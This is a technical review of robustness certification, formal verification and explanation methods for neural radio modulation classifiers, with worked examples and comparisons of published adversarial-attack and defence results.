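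In tests with VT-CNN2, filtering and noise together raised accuracy by an average of 19.37% under FGSM and 18.21% under PGD. The filter weakened the perturbation relative to the signal by only about 1.3 dB, averaged over ten of the eleven modulations. For single-sideband AM, it strengthened the relative perturbation by almost 7 dB because it removed most of the signal. Wen and colleagues also saw a filter help more than the change in power would suggest, but not when they kept the perturbation inside the passband. Zhang and colleagues didn't test such an attack.

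The certification used 10,000 noisy copies per signal, a confidence of 99.9% and σ = 0.001. Even if all 10,000 copies get the same label, p can't exceed about 0.9993, so R can't exceed 0.0032. For 128 samples, a perturbation of this size is at least 14 dB below the smoothing noise, whatever the scale of the signals. The weakest attack in the accuracy comparison was limited to 0.005, so on this reading the proofs covered none of the attacks at full strength.

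The value of σ is in some doubt, however. Zhang and colleagues also call 0.001 the variance of the noise, and they mention certified radii of 0.01 and 0.02 as examples. Those radii would be possible if the standard deviation were √0.001, or about 0.032, which would raise the limit to about 0.10.

Zhang and colleagues report the certified accuracies only as curves, and their text is inconsistent about which method did best. When discussing the curves, they write that ordinary smoothing "consistently outperforms other models" and that filtered smoothing beats adversarial training. In their conclusion, they claim that filtered smoothing also beats ordinary smoothing. The experiment provides stronger evidence that filtering defends against common attacks than that it improves provable robustness.

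Later certificates for radio networks cover tasks other than modulation classification. *Towards Trustworthy Wi-Fi CSI-based Sensing* (2025) applies smoothing to networks that sense their surroundings through changes in a Wi-Fi channel, and scales the noise to the data. *A Speculative GLRT-Backed Approach for Robust Deep Learning-Based Array Processing* (2025) backs up a neural network with a likelihood-ratio test, which compares how well competing explanations fit the measurements. The robustness theorem applies to the test, which also stayed accurate under attack when the paper simulated finding a signal's direction. A likelihood-based modulation classifier could back up a neural one in the same way, but only where its channel model is correct.

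In this literature, "certified" sometimes describes defenses that have no proof. The array-processing paper uses the word for adversarial training and denoising, then notes that neither comes with a guarantee. The survey *Secure Communications, Sensing, and Computing Towards Next-Generation Networks* (2026) concludes that methods with a guarantee typically cover only small perturbations, which agrees with the decibel calculation.

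### Bounding every layer

Formal verification analyses the trained network directly, without smoothing noise, to try to prove that one label scores highest for every input in a chosen region. *Neural Network Verification for Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding* (Le, Duong and colleagues, 2026) describes the main techniques, which trade speed against precision.

The fastest method is interval bound propagation. It starts with the range of each input and computes the range of every value, layer by layer, up to the output. Suppose x₁ lies between 0.9 and 1.1, x₂ lies between −0.1 and 0.1, and a layer computes a = x₁ + x₂ and b = x₁ − x₂. Both a and b then lie between 0.8 and 1.2. If the correct label's score exceeds its rival's by 0.3 + a − b, the method bounds this lead between −0.1 and 0.7, so it can't prove that the label won't change. But a − b equals 2x₂, so the lead is always at least 0.1.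 The method's bounds are too loose because it treats a and b as independent, although both depend on the same inputs. In a deep network, this looseness builds up until the bounds are useless.

Linear relaxation keeps track of these shared inputs. It bounds each value above and below by a weighted sum of the original inputs, which would solve the example exactly. The difficulty comes from steps such as the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. If a ReLU's input has a known sign, its output is an exact linear function. If the input can range from l < 0 to u > 0, the method encloses the bent curve between two straight lines:

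αz ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l)

where z is the ReLU's input and α can be any number from 0 to 1. A program called α-CROWN adjusts α for each such ReLU to tighten the final bound.

Both methods are incomplete, meaning they can fail to prove a true statement. Complete verifiers can split an undecided ReLU into two cases, one with a negative input and one with a positive input. Each case removes one source of imprecision. Given enough time, the verifier either proves the statement or finds a real counterexample, but k undecided ReLUs can produce up to 2ᵏ cases.

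In 2019, Cohen and colleagues wrote that exact methods could handle networks with at most about 100,000 activations, the values computed between input and output. Verifiers now handle much larger networks. *Learning Lookahead Lemmas for Neural Network Verification* (2026) reports proofs with the complete verifier α,β-CROWN for image networks with 14.4 to 31.6 million parameters.

An annual competition compares the leading verification tools. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, list 30 sets of problems. The largest uses an image network with 138 million parameters and about 150,000 inputs, but its inclusion doesn't mean that any tool solved it. α,β-CROWN finished first. It had also won every year from 2021 to 2025, according to *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*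 (2026).

Radio inputs should be small enough for these tools. One set of image problems has 3,072 inputs per image and gives a tool an average of 100 seconds for each. Even a recording of 1,024 IQ samples has fewer, at 2,048. VT-CNN2 consists of convolutional and fully connected layers, which the tools support, and α,β-CROWN can also analyse recurrent networks and transformers. But the competition includes no radio classifier, and nobody appears to have published a formal verification of a modulation classifier that takes IQ samples. Le and colleagues list earlier proofs about neural networks that choose antennas, predict mobile traffic and control transmission power in wireless systems.

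Le and colleagues' own work comes closer, because it verifies a network that receives radio symbols. The network reconstructs a transmitted image, and the proof limits the average error per pixel over a range of channel conditions. An ordinary version of the network was so sensitive that its error bound exceeded 1, which is not useful because pixel values only run from 0 to 1. They then retrained the network with a penalty on its Lipschitz constant, which limits how much the output can change for a given change in the input. An upper estimate of this constant fell from 215.6 to 25.5, and the error bound fell to 0.08. A modulation classifier would probably also need to be trained in a way that makes it easier to verify.

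Le and colleagues represent a phase error in a way that would also suit modulation classifiers. If the receiver misestimates the channel's phase, every symbol rotates by the same angle. They make this rotation the network's first layer and let the verifier vary only its cosine and sine. Giving each symbol its own interval would allow symbols to rotate by different angles, which a phase error cannot cause. With phase errors of up to 10 degrees, they could certify 192 cases, compared with 19 when they used separate intervals.

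The certified limit was also tested by transmitting images between two small software-defined radios. The worst error was 0.082, below the limit of 0.128. The proof makes the simplifying assumption that the receiver has corrected the signal's amplitude exactly, so testing on hardware is a useful way to look for violations of the limit. However, a limited number of transmissions can't confirm that it always holds.

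### What a certificate leaves out

A classifier's answer can be stable but wrong. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) stress in *Position* that an input can receive a certificate even after an attack has changed its label.

Suppose a jammer has altered a 16QAM signal enough that the network labels it QPSK. The receiver never sees the original, so it computes the radius around the altered signal, which can be large if most noisy copies are also labeled QPSK. If the operator knows that the attacker's perturbation was smaller than the radius, the original signal would have received the same label. Without a limit on the attacker's power at the receiver, the operator can't tell from the radius whether an attack took place. An attacker who sees the radius can also learn where a search for perturbations would fail, so Cullen and colleagues recommend showing certificates only to people with trusted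 access to the model.

Spoofing lies outside the proof altogether, because a certificate for the modulation label has no bearing on who sent the signal.

A certified classifier can still contain a backdoor if the trigger is larger than the certified radius. The strongest trigger in the attribution-guided attack by Salmi and Bogucka has a PSR of about −29 dB averaged over the whole recording, well above the −43 dB of the worked example. A radius larger than the trigger would rule it out for the signals the certificate covered. Other certificates cover changes to the training data. *Certified Robustness to Label-Flipping Attacks via Randomized Smoothing* (2020) adapts smoothing to attackers who change training labels, but a backdoor attacker usually changes the signals too.

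Which perturbations the proof covers also depends on how it measures their size. In the worked example, R limits the total energy over 2,048 I and Q values. An FGSM perturbation, which changes every value equally, stays within R only if each change is below about 0.005. Formal verifiers often limit the change to each value separately. A proof for changes of up to 0.005 per value would cover that FGSM perturbation, but not a short pulse that puts the same energy into one sample.

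Many ordinary channel effects are large by either measure. Rotating the recording in the worked example by 0.42 degrees moves it by 0.233, the full certified radius. A rotation of 10 degrees moves it 24 times as far and is equivalent to a PSR of −15 dB. A network trained on such rotations may handle them easily, but a certificate for small additions doesn't prove that it does. Encoding the rotation as Le and colleagues do could prove it for phase. Timing shifts and echoes would each need their own encoding.

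A proof about a network may also not apply to the version running in the receiver. Ladner and colleagues point out that many verification algorithms assume exact arithmetic, but computers round every result, so an answer very close to a boundary can change from one implementation to another. Radio hardware may run a compressed version of the network that uses less precise numbers. That version would need its own proof, as would a retrained network. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* found that certified robustness can differ greatly between networks trained the same way except for the random starting point.

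## What do explanation methods show about a modulation classifier?

Explanation methods are meant to show why a classifier gave its answer, while attack tests and proofs deal with whether that answer can change. For example, an explanation method might be used to find out whether a network that labels QPSK signals correctly relies on the four symbol positions or on a quirk of its training data. Most explanation methods compute an attribution for each part of the input. An attribution is faithful if it matches what the network computes, but many attributions look plausible without being faithful.

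### Following the gradient

The simplest attribution, gradient saliency, uses the same kind of gradient as a white-box attack. Let s be the network's score for the chosen modulation, before the network converts its scores to probabilities. The saliency of sample n is

√((∂s/∂Iₙ)² + (∂s/∂Qₙ)²)

A sample's saliency measures how fast the classifier's score would change if that sample changed slightly, which can differ from how much the sample contributed to the score. Suppose the score rises with the evidence until it reaches a ceiling of 1, and two parts of a signal each supply enough evidence to reach it. A slight change to either part leaves the score at 1, so both parts have zero saliency even though they supplied all the evidence.

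Grad-CAM works with larger features. Each filter in a convolutional network's last convolutional layer produces a feature map, a list of how strongly the filter responds at each moment. If fₖ(v) is the response of filter k at position v, Grad-CAM computes

αₖ = average over v of ∂s/∂fₖ(v)

w(v) = max(0, Σₖ αₖ·fₖ(v))

The weight αₖ is positive if a stronger response from filter k would raise the score. For example, if one filter has a response of 2 and a weight of 0.8, and another has a response of 1 and a weight of −0.5, the attribution w at that moment is 1.6 − 0.5 = 1.1. The program then stretches w to the length of the recording. The resulting map of influential moments is blurred because each position in the last layer depends on many input samples.

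### Removing part of the signal

Occlusion measures how much a segment of the signal contributes to the classifier's score. The tester replaces the segment, runs the classifier again and records how far the score falls. This requires no access to the network's parameters. *RML2016.10a* recordings have 128 samples at 8 samples per symbol, so testing 16 segments of one symbol's length takes 17 runs, including one on the original.

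Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Visualizing Deep Learning-based Radio Modulation Classifier*, used a version that searches over all the samples at once. Each sample xₙ gets a weight wₙ between 0 and 1, and the program replaces it with

(1 − wₙ)·xₙ + ξ·wₙ

where ξ is a constant filler value. The program then looks for the weights that minimise

p + λ₁·Σ|wₙ| + λ₂·Σ|wₙ₊₁ − wₙ|³

Here p is the probability that the network still assigns to its original label. The second term penalises removing more samples than necessary, and the third penalises abrupt changes in weight between neighbouring samples. The samples with the largest weights are those whose removal most reduces p.

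Score-CAM combines occlusion with feature maps. It turns each map into a mask, multiplies the signal by the mask, and gives the map more weight if the masked signal still scores highly. *Building Trust in IQ-Based RF Deep Learning Models for Wireless Applications* (Trudeau and Chowdhury, 2025) adapts Score-CAM to IQ samples and adds a version that removes one narrow frequency band at a time to find which frequencies influence the classification.

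### Dividing the score among three time windows

Occlusion removes one part while the others stay in place, which distorts the result when parts work together. Shapley values, which come from game theory, avoid this by accounting for every combination of parts.

Divide a QPSK recording into three time windows. Windows A and B each contain some of the four symbol positions, and window C contains a burst of noise. Suppose the network gives these probabilities for QPSK when only the listed windows remain and a neutral signal replaces the others:

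| Windows kept | None | A | B | C | A, B | A, C | B, C | A, B, C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of QPSK | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.84 |

The explanation method then restores the windows one at a time, in each of the six possible orders, and credits each window with the change that restoring it causes.

| Order | Credit to A | Credit to B | Credit to C |
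|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 0.20 | 0.60 | −0.06 |
| A, C, B | 0.20 | 0.54 | 0 |
| B, A, C | 0.70 | 0.10 | −0.06 |
| B, C, A | 0.64 | 0.10 | 0 |
| C, A, B | 0.20 | 0.54 | 0 |
| C, B, A | 0.64 | 0.10 | 0 |
| Average | 0.43 | 0.33 | −0.02 |

The averages are the Shapley values. They add up to 0.74, the rise from 0.10 to 0.84. Window C's value is negative because its noise makes QPSK slightly less likely. Occlusion would score the windows 0.64, 0.54 and −0.06, which add up to 1.12, because it counts the joint effect of A and B twice. If A and B are interchangeable, occlusion gives them too little credit. For example, if either window alone gave a probability of 0.84 and C had no effect, removing only A or only B would change nothing, so both would score zero, whereas their Shapley values would be 0.37 each.

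For n parts, the general formula is

φᵢ = Σ [|S|!·(n − |S| − 1)!/n!]·[v(S with i) − v(S)]

where v(S) is the score when only the parts in S remain, |S| is the number of parts in S, and the sum covers every set S that leaves out part i. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the parts in S arrive before part i.

SHAP (Shapley additive explanations) is a family of methods for computing or estimating these values for a trained model. *The Need for Standardized Explainability* (2020) gives the SHAP explanation as a sum, φ₀ + Σφⱼzⱼ, where zⱼ is 1 if part j is present and 0 if it is missing. In the example, φ₀ is 0.10. *Information Importance-Aware Defense against Adversarial Attack for Automatic Modulation Classification* (2024), which uses SHAP to repair attacked signals, lists three properties that distinguish SHAP from other attribution methods. The attributions add up to the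 model's output (local accuracy), a missing part gets zero (missingness), and a part's attribution doesn't fall if the model changes so that the part contributes more (consistency).

These properties ensure a consistent division of the score, but they don't determine what "missing" means for a radio signal. The probabilities in the example depend on the signal that replaces the missing windows. The number of combinations also grows quickly. Three windows have 8 combinations and 16 have 65,536, but 128 separate samples have about 3 × 10³⁸, so SHAP programs have to estimate the values from a small selection of them.

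### Why IQ samples are hard to explain

When an attribution highlights a dog's ears in a photograph, anyone can see why they support the label "dog", but a highlighted stretch of an IQ recording means little, even to an engineer. Trudeau and Chowdhury point out that a network may classify a few hundred samples, a tiny fraction of a second, while a person needs a longer stretch to recognise a signal. They therefore combine the attributions of successive recordings and lay them over a spectrogram. Huang and colleagues instead colour the samples on a plot of I against Q, where the ideal symbol positions are visible. In their survey *Explainable AI for Next-Generation Wireless Physical Layer*, Xiao, Hu and colleagues (2026) argue that scores for individual inputs are insufficient until someone relates them to radio concepts such as modulation patterns or channel statistics.

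Some changes alter every sample without changing the modulation. For example, rotating a BPSK signal by a quarter of a cycle moves its symbols from the I axis to the Q axis. A method that scores I and Q separately could then move all the credit from I to Q, although the evidence for BPSK is the same. Giving each moment a single score, as Huang and colleagues do, avoids this problem. A time shift should move the highlights by the same amount without otherwise changing them.

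If the highlights change in some other way, the cause could be either the explanation or the classifier. Davaslioglu and Sagduyu's classifier, for example, seems to have relied on absolute phase, so a faithful explanation should change when the signal rotates.

The evidence for a modulation may also be spread over the whole recording. The cumulant C₄₂, for example, is averaged over all the samples. If a network had learned a similar statistic, its attribution would be nearly even over time. Such an attribution would be faithful but wouldn't show what the network measures.

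Removing a segment causes the most serious difficulty, because the classifier can also respond to whatever replaces it. CPFSK, for example, changes frequency while keeping its amplitude constant. Replacing a segment with silence changes the amplitude, which never happens in real CPFSK, so the score may fall because of the gap rather than because the segment was important. Filling the gap with a piece of another CPFSK signal keeps the amplitude constant but usually creates phase jumps at the joins, and phase jumps are typical of phase-shift keying.

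Huang and colleagues tried filler values of 0, 0.01 and 0.049 (the average of their input signals) and saw that the choice affected their pictures. They considered zero unnatural and found that larger values made it harder for the search to converge, so they chose 0.01, which is still almost silence. For SHAP, *Explainable Deep Learning Based Adversarial Defense for Automatic Modulation Classification* notes that it is difficult to find one reference signal that suits every case, and that averaging over several takes a lot of computation.

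Tian, Xu and colleagues (2024) address the replacement problem with a method called MASE, presented in *Toward Learning Model-Agnostic Explanations for Deep Learning-Based Signal Modulation Classifiers*. MASE is an example of the approach described in *Model-Agnostic Interpretability of Machine Learning* (2016), in which the tester treats the model as a black box, changes its inputs and fits a simple, readable model to its responses. MASE divides a signal into short subsequences and generates variations that stay close to the kind of signal the classifier normally receives. It then fits a linear model to the classifier's outputs and uses the coefficients as attributions for the moments in the recording. The linear model describes the classifier only near that signal.

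### Do the highlights match communications theory?

Huang and colleagues' study is the most detailed comparison with theory. They trained LeNet (a small convolutional network), ResNet (a deeper one) and a long short-term memory (LSTM) network (a type of recurrent network) on RML2016.10a signals with SNRs from 0 to 18 dB. At 18 dB, the networks' accuracies were about 86%, 92% and 92%, respectively.

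For BPSK and QPSK, the convolutional networks' highlights were mainly on the transitions between symbols. LeNet's followed the path from one ideal symbol position to another, while ResNet's stayed nearer the positions. The LSTM's highlights were on samples close to the ideal positions, which Huang and colleagues compare to the knowledge of human experts. The convolutional networks' highlights were almost the same whether the input was IQ samples or amplitude and phase, which suggests that they reflect the signal more than its format.

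Both kinds of highlight make sense in theory. A textbook receiver filters the signal, then keeps one value per symbol, taken when the wave reaches its ideal position. Because the filter combines samples from before and after that moment, transitions carry information too. They also reveal the pulse shape, which is a concern because pulses in the benchmark are more uniform than those of real transmitters. A highlighted transition could mean that the network has learned how BPSK moves between its two positions or how GNU Radio shapes a pulse.

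The contrast between the networks is less certain than it looks in the pictures, because Huang and colleagues used Grad-CAM to explain the convolutional networks and the mask search to explain the LSTM. Grad-CAM produces blurred, continuous highlights, which naturally cover transitions, while the mask search tends to highlight a few isolated samples. They also tried the mask search on ResNet, but it did not converge, so no network has explanations from both methods.

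Some of the match could also be due to chance. At 8 samples per symbol, only about one sample in eight falls at the centre of a symbol, so even a random selection would consist mostly of transitions. Huang and colleagues don't compare their highlights with random ones. They also chose the settings of the mask search partly to make the highlights smooth enough for a physical explanation, so some of the resemblance to expert knowledge may come from those settings.

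The same study convincingly explains one kind of error. When Huang and colleagues cut each recording in half and retrained ResNet, its accuracy fell from 92% to 90%. In one QPSK recording, the first half contained only two of the four symbol positions, and ResNet misclassified it as BPSK. The second half kept most of the original features, and ResNet labelled it correctly. If the symbols are random, the chance that a 64-sample recording with 8 symbols contains at most two positions is about one in 43. With 16 symbols, the chance is about one in 11,000. The error came from missing information, so a better network could do little to prevent it. In another example, LeNet labelled a 16QAM signal as 8PSK, and the highlighted samples formed a ring, the shape of 8PSK.

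*Noise-Aware Ensemble Learning for Efficient Radar Modulation Recognition* (2024) computes gradient maps over time-frequency images, which are similar to spectrograms. When the recognition network gave wrong answers, its maps highlighted noisy areas that contained no signal. A second network therefore uses the map to assess whether the answer is reliable. This check can detect when the recognition network relies on the wrong part of the image, but not when it relies on a misleading feature within the signal.

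### A classifier that reasons through named concepts

The methods described so far explain a network after training, whereas a concept bottleneck model builds the explanation into the classifier. One network estimates properties that people have named in advance, and a second network chooses the class from those estimates alone.

Wong and McPherson (2021), in *Explainable Neural Network-based Modulation Classification via Concept Bottleneck Models*, used five concepts. Four are yes-or-no properties: whether the signal is analogue, and whether it carries information in its amplitude, phase or frequency. The fifth is the modulation's order M (the number of different symbols), which they encode as 1/log₂M. For 16QAM, the correct values are no, yes, yes, no and 0.25. The second network uses the five values to choose among eight modulations and pure noise.

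They trained the pair in three ways. In the independent version, the second network learns from the correct concepts, so its training data contains none of the first network's mistakes. In the sequential version, it learns from the first network's estimates. In the joint version, both networks train together, with 30% of the loss for the final label and 70% for the concepts. The table compares their accuracy with that of an ordinary convolutional network.

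| Classifier | SNRs used in training (0 to 20 dB) | SNRs outside that range (−5 to −1 and 21 to 25 dB) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 86.2% | 68.4% |
| Independent | 86.7% | 71.5% |
| Sequential | 86.9% | 70.4% |
| Joint | 87.2% | 68.8% |

In this test, using readable concepts did not reduce accuracy. The differences in the first column are small enough that training from another random starting point might change the order. The signals were simpler than real ones, since the simulation included noise and frequency offsets but no phase offsets or echoes.

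The joint version scored highest in the first column but had the least informative concepts. Its order estimates for 16 and 64 merged into a single range, while the independent version kept them apart. The encoding may have contributed to this, because the values for 16 and 64 (0.25 and 0.167) are much closer than those for 2 and 4 (1 and 0.5). Training used squared errors, so the penalty for confusing 16 with 64 was only 1/36 of the penalty for confusing 2 with 4.

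The merging also makes the explanation harder to trust. The correct values for the other four concepts are the same for 16QAM and 64QAM. If the joint classifier can still distinguish the two, it must be using small deviations in the estimates that mean nothing to a person.

Even accurate concepts explain only the last part of the calculation. The network that estimates them has about 9.8 million parameters, while the one that turns them into a label has 5,129. When a signal is labeled 16QAM, an operator can see that it was classified as digital, with information in its amplitude and phase and an order of 16, but those properties are the definition of 16QAM. The concepts don't show which features of the recording led to those estimates. They are more useful when the label is wrong, because they show which property the network estimated incorrectly.

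Wong and McPherson also tested the concepts on six modulations that were absent from training, including 16PSK and 32QAM. The estimates for analogue, amplitude and phase remained good, but those for frequency and order got worse, especially for wideband FM and two digital forms of frequency modulation. They suggest that a retrained second network could use the concepts to name new modulations, but they didn't test this.

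### Testing whether an explanation is faithful

An explanation's agreement with theory is weak evidence that it is faithful to the network, because the network may have learned something outside the theory. A faithful explanation of such a network would look wrong to an expert. Researchers therefore also test explanations against the network itself.

A deletion test removes the highest-ranked parts of the input and measures how far the score falls. Suppose removing the top 10% of samples lowers the probability of the label from 0.9 to 0.3, while removing a random 10% lowers it to 0.8. The top-ranked samples then affect the output more than random ones do. If both removals lower it to 0.3, the ranking is no better than random on this test. Xiao and colleagues describe tests of this kind, which either mask the highlighted parts or add noise to them. As with occlusion, the score may fall because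 the replacement values make the signal look unnatural. The test also favours methods such as the mask search, which choose samples because removing them lowers the probability.

Tian and colleagues measured faithfulness automatically on two datasets and four classifiers. They report that MASE was 44.7% more faithful than two established methods, 30.6% more robust and 44.1% less sensitive (lower sensitivity is better). These gains are relative, so they show that MASE is the best choice of the three but not that its explanations are accurate. Huang and colleagues report no separate faithfulness test, although their mask search uses deletion to find the important samples.

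A second test replaces the network's learned parameters with random numbers and recomputes the explanation. The randomised network can no longer classify modulations, so an explanation of what the original had learned should change completely. If the highlights stay on the symbol transitions, they come from the shape of the signal or the design of the network rather than from anything learned. Adebayo and colleagues popularised this test in 2018 and found that some well-known explanation methods for images failed it. Neither Huang and colleagues nor Trudeau and Chowdhury report trying it on their radio networks. The test would be particularly useful for the transition highlights, because the signal changes fastest at transitions and even an untrained filter may respond strongly there.

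In a third test, the tester plants a known cue in the training data, such as a faint tone in every QPSK signal. The tester then adds the tone to BPSK signals. If their label changes to QPSK, the network has learned to use the tone, as it would a backdoor trigger. A faithful explanation therefore has to highlight the tone's frequency. A map over time might fail this test even if it were computed correctly, because the tone is present at every moment.

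Trudeau and Chowdhury came close to this test with a cue they discovered rather than planted. They examined ORACLE, a network that identifies Wi-Fi transmitters by their hardware flaws, using recordings of six radios. It was 99.7% accurate on ordinary recordings. Changes in phase and frequency hardly affected it, but changes in signal power did, which suggested that it relied on power.

They then replaced part of a recording with random noise. When the noise was weak, the Score-CAM map behaved as an engineer would hope, with highlights on the Wi-Fi packet and none on the noise. When the noise had the same average power as the signal, some highlights appeared on it, but the network still didn't identify it as the transmitter. Finally, they matched the noise to the typical power of one particular radio, and ORACLE identified it as that radio. The result held for 100 randomly chosen recordings.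 (The paper's abstract gives 99.7% as the rate at which noise passed for a legitimate signal, but the main text gives that figure only as the accuracy on ordinary recordings.)

The first map may have been faithful, since it correctly located the part of the recording that determined the answer. But a map of locations can't show whether a classifier is using a radio's hardware flaws or its power, because both are present throughout the packet. The accuracy tests first suggested which one the classifier was using, and the test with matched noise confirmed it. Adding a "noise" class to the training data reduced the misidentifications to less than 1%.

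The same experiment on T-PRIME, a network that recognises Wi-Fi formats, gave a different result. Whatever its power, the noise produced internal features resembling those of one format, whose many carriers look much like noise. Neither network classifies modulations, but the test would be easy to run on a modulation classifier because it needs only a noise source and a way to vary the noise's power.

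## Can an explanation serve as evidence of security?

An engineer might cite an explanation to support three claims: that the developers have found a classifier's faults, that the operator will notice an attack, or that the classifier has no weakness an attacker can exploit. Explanations are of some use in finding faults. The evidence that they reveal attacks is weak, because the tests leave out attackers who know about the explanation. An attribution alone can't show that no exploitable weakness exists, and even an explanation with a proof establishes less than it seems to.

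### Finding faults with perturbations

An adversarial perturbation is a kind of explanation, because its direction shows which small changes to a signal affect the classifier most. *SafeAMC* (Maroto, Bovet and Frossard, 2021) uses perturbations this way to compare ordinary classifiers with adversarially trained ones.

The main robustness test used RML2018.01A, with an attacker who had full knowledge of the final network and ran 20 steps of PGD. The table shows accuracy for a version of VT-CNN2 and for a ResNet.

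| Network | Attack used in training | No attack | PSR −25 dB | PSR −20 dB | PSR −15 dB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VT-CNN2 | None | 45.2% | 9.9% | 5.1% | 2.0% |
| VT-CNN2 | −20 dB | 37.2% | 29.2% | 25.1% | 13.7% |
| VT-CNN2 | −15 dB | 32.4% | 30.4% | 27.8% | 21.4% |
| ResNet | None | 60.8% | 24.6% | 17.7% | 10.6% |
| ResNet | −20 dB | 36.1% | 34.2% | 32.5% | 28.6% |
| ResNet | −15 dB | 31.2% | 30.5% | 30.0% | 28.1% |

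Adversarial training made both networks more robust, but the ResNet lost about 25 percentage points of clean accuracy and gained 15 points under attack at a PSR of −20 dB. When Maroto and colleagues added noise after the attack, at an SNR of 20 dB, the normally trained ResNet's accuracy rose from 17.7% to 25.1%, while that of the ResNet adversarially trained at −20 dB barely changed.

They simulated a simpler dataset to see what the networks had learned. It had 16 digital modulations with known symbols, an SNR of 20 dB and no distortion except noise. They trained VT-CNN2 on it with and without attacks, then used FGSM at a PSR of −20 dB to make signals look more like BPSK to each network, and plotted the symbols before and after.

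A likelihood-based classifier provides a standard for comparison. If noise of power N is the only disturbance, the logarithm of the likelihood of BPSK for a received symbol y is roughly

−|y − b|²/N + constant

where b is the BPSK point nearest to y. The most efficient way to make BPSK more likely is therefore to move y straight towards b. For a symbol received at I = 1.1 and Q = 0.2, the nearest point is I = 1 and Q = 0, so the best shift lowers I by 0.1 and Q by 0.2.

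With the ordinary network, the perturbation moved the symbols of a BPSK signal in seemingly random directions. With the adversarially trained network, it reduced their scatter along the Q axis, as the likelihood calculation predicts, but not along the I axis. Maroto and colleagues attribute the difference to the mix of modulations in training, few of which have almost no Q component. This still departs from the likelihood-based decision, because noise on the Q axis is equally likely under BPSK and PAM4, so only the I values can separate those two.

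In the plots of a QPSK signal, the perturbation from the adversarially trained network moved the symbols further towards the BPSK points than the one from the ordinary network, yet only the ordinary network changed its label to BPSK. At unit power, with the QPSK symbols on the diagonals, moving every symbol halfway to its nearest BPSK point requires a PSR of about −8 dB. The ordinary network changed its label at about a fifteenth of that power, so it must have relied on something other than the positions of the symbols, a fault that the perturbation exposed.

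The same geometry shows that some vulnerability comes from the task. In a separate test on RML2016.10a, a VT-CNN2 trained on attacks at −20 dB could no longer distinguish 16QAM from 64QAM. Maroto and colleagues suspect that perturbations of this strength actually turn one scheme into the other. At unit power, moving every noise-free 16QAM symbol halfway to the nearest 64QAM point takes a PSR of almost exactly −20 dB, which supports this. They suggest setting the attack's power separately for each modulation.

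Maroto and colleagues plotted only two signals and gave no measure of agreement across the dataset. They could have computed the angle between each network's perturbation and the likelihood-based one and averaged it over thousands of signals. FGSM also changes every value by the same amount, so its perturbations can at best match the direction of the likelihood-based shift, not its size.

### Did better features make the network robust?

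Maroto and colleagues conclude that robust networks are also more interpretable. *Explainable Deep Learning Based Adversarial Defense for Automatic Modulation Classification* summarises a similar result from *RobustRMC* (2024), in which adversarial training helped classifiers refocus on key regions of the signal.

Adversarial training may produce both interpretable features and robustness, so neither result shows that the features cause the robustness. The training penalises a network for relying on any pattern that a weak perturbation can erase. The positions of QPSK symbols are hard to erase, and engineers also look for them. If this explanation is right, a network could have interpretable features without being robust, if it also used fragile features that the explanation of its decisions did not reveal.

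Researchers could test for a causal link by training a model for one property and measuring the other. *SoK* (Bhusal, Veerabhadran and colleagues, 2022), a survey of explanation methods in security, cites research in which training a model to give stable explanations could improve its robustness. That makes a causal link plausible, although an engineer wouldn't necessarily find a stable explanation sensible. In radio, researchers could test the link directly by attacking the concept bottleneck classifiers of Wong and McPherson, which estimate named properties by design. If readable concepts improve robustness, these classifiers should withstand attacks better than an ordinary network with the same accuracy.

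Until someone runs such a test, features that resemble communications theory give a reason to expect fewer accidental errors, but they don't measure robustness. The adversarially trained ResNet still mislabelled two thirds of signals at a PSR of −20 dB.

### Whose explanation finds the fault?

Developers who use attributions to look for faults also have to choose a method, and the methods often disagree. Bhusal and colleagues compared several on a network that detects anomalies in computer logs. For a sequence of ten events, three methods scored the first event highest, while others scored it as evidence against an anomaly. A security expert with more than ten years' experience thought this event should not have ranked highly.

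Bhusal and colleagues also measured faithfulness as the correlation between a feature's attribution and the fall in the model's output when that feature changes. The average across their tests ranged from 0.105 for the plain gradient to 0.777 for integrated gradients, which averages gradients along a path from a reference input to the actual one. SHAP scored 0.171. A good score did not guarantee a useful explanation, since occlusion scored 0.676 but they judged its explanations poor.

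Experts can make the problem worse by choosing the explanation they expected. One expert was shown feature rankings from eight explanation methods for a network that detects malicious PDF files, and said they would use only the methods that ranked a particular image feature first. A developer who selects methods this way will tend to overlook faults that conflict with expert knowledge.

An attribution is therefore best used to suggest an experiment, such as the matched-noise test with which Trudeau and Chowdhury showed that ORACLE relied on signal power. Once an experiment confirms a fault, the evidence no longer depends on the explanation that prompted the experiment.

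### Using attributions to repair attacked signals

The 2025 defence described in *Explainable Deep Learning Based Adversarial Defense for Automatic Modulation Classification* uses explanations while the receiver is operating. Its name is SHAP-AFT, where AFT stands for adversarial fine-tuning. It works as follows:

1. A detection network decides whether a received signal has been attacked. Signals that pass go straight to the ordinary classifier.
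2. The receiver also holds 330 labelled signals that have undergone the same attack. For each of them, the program computes how much every sample contributed to the score of the correct modulation.
3. It adds the contributions of I and Q at each of the 128 positions, then sums over all the labelled signals. The positions with the most negative totals are those where the attack did most harm.
4. It deletes those positions from 2,000 attacked training signals and fine-tunes the classifier on the shortened signals.
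5. It deletes the same positions from the attacked signals it needs to identify, and classifies them with the new network.

The program estimates the contribution of an input value xᵢ as the average of

(xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∂f/∂xᵢ, computed at x′ + α(x − x′)

where f is the score, x′ is a randomly chosen reference signal and α is a random number between 0 and 1.

The experiments used RML2016.10a signals with SNRs above 7 dB. The attacks were FGSM, PGD, Carlini-Wagner and the basic iterative method (BIM), which repeats small FGSM steps. The four baselines were adversarial training with FGSM, with BIM and with PGD, and a form of random smoothing.

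At the strongest attack setting, which nominally allowed each value to change by 0.1, SHAP-AFT improved on the undefended network's accuracy by about 25% under FGSM, 51% under BIM and 34% under PGD. Under Carlini-Wagner, it beat the other defences by more than 20%. (These appear to be percentage points.) Adversarial training with PGD remained competitive against weak PGD attacks. Reducing the labelled signals from 330 to 40 lowered accuracy by about 9% at the strongest setting and barely changed it at weaker ones.

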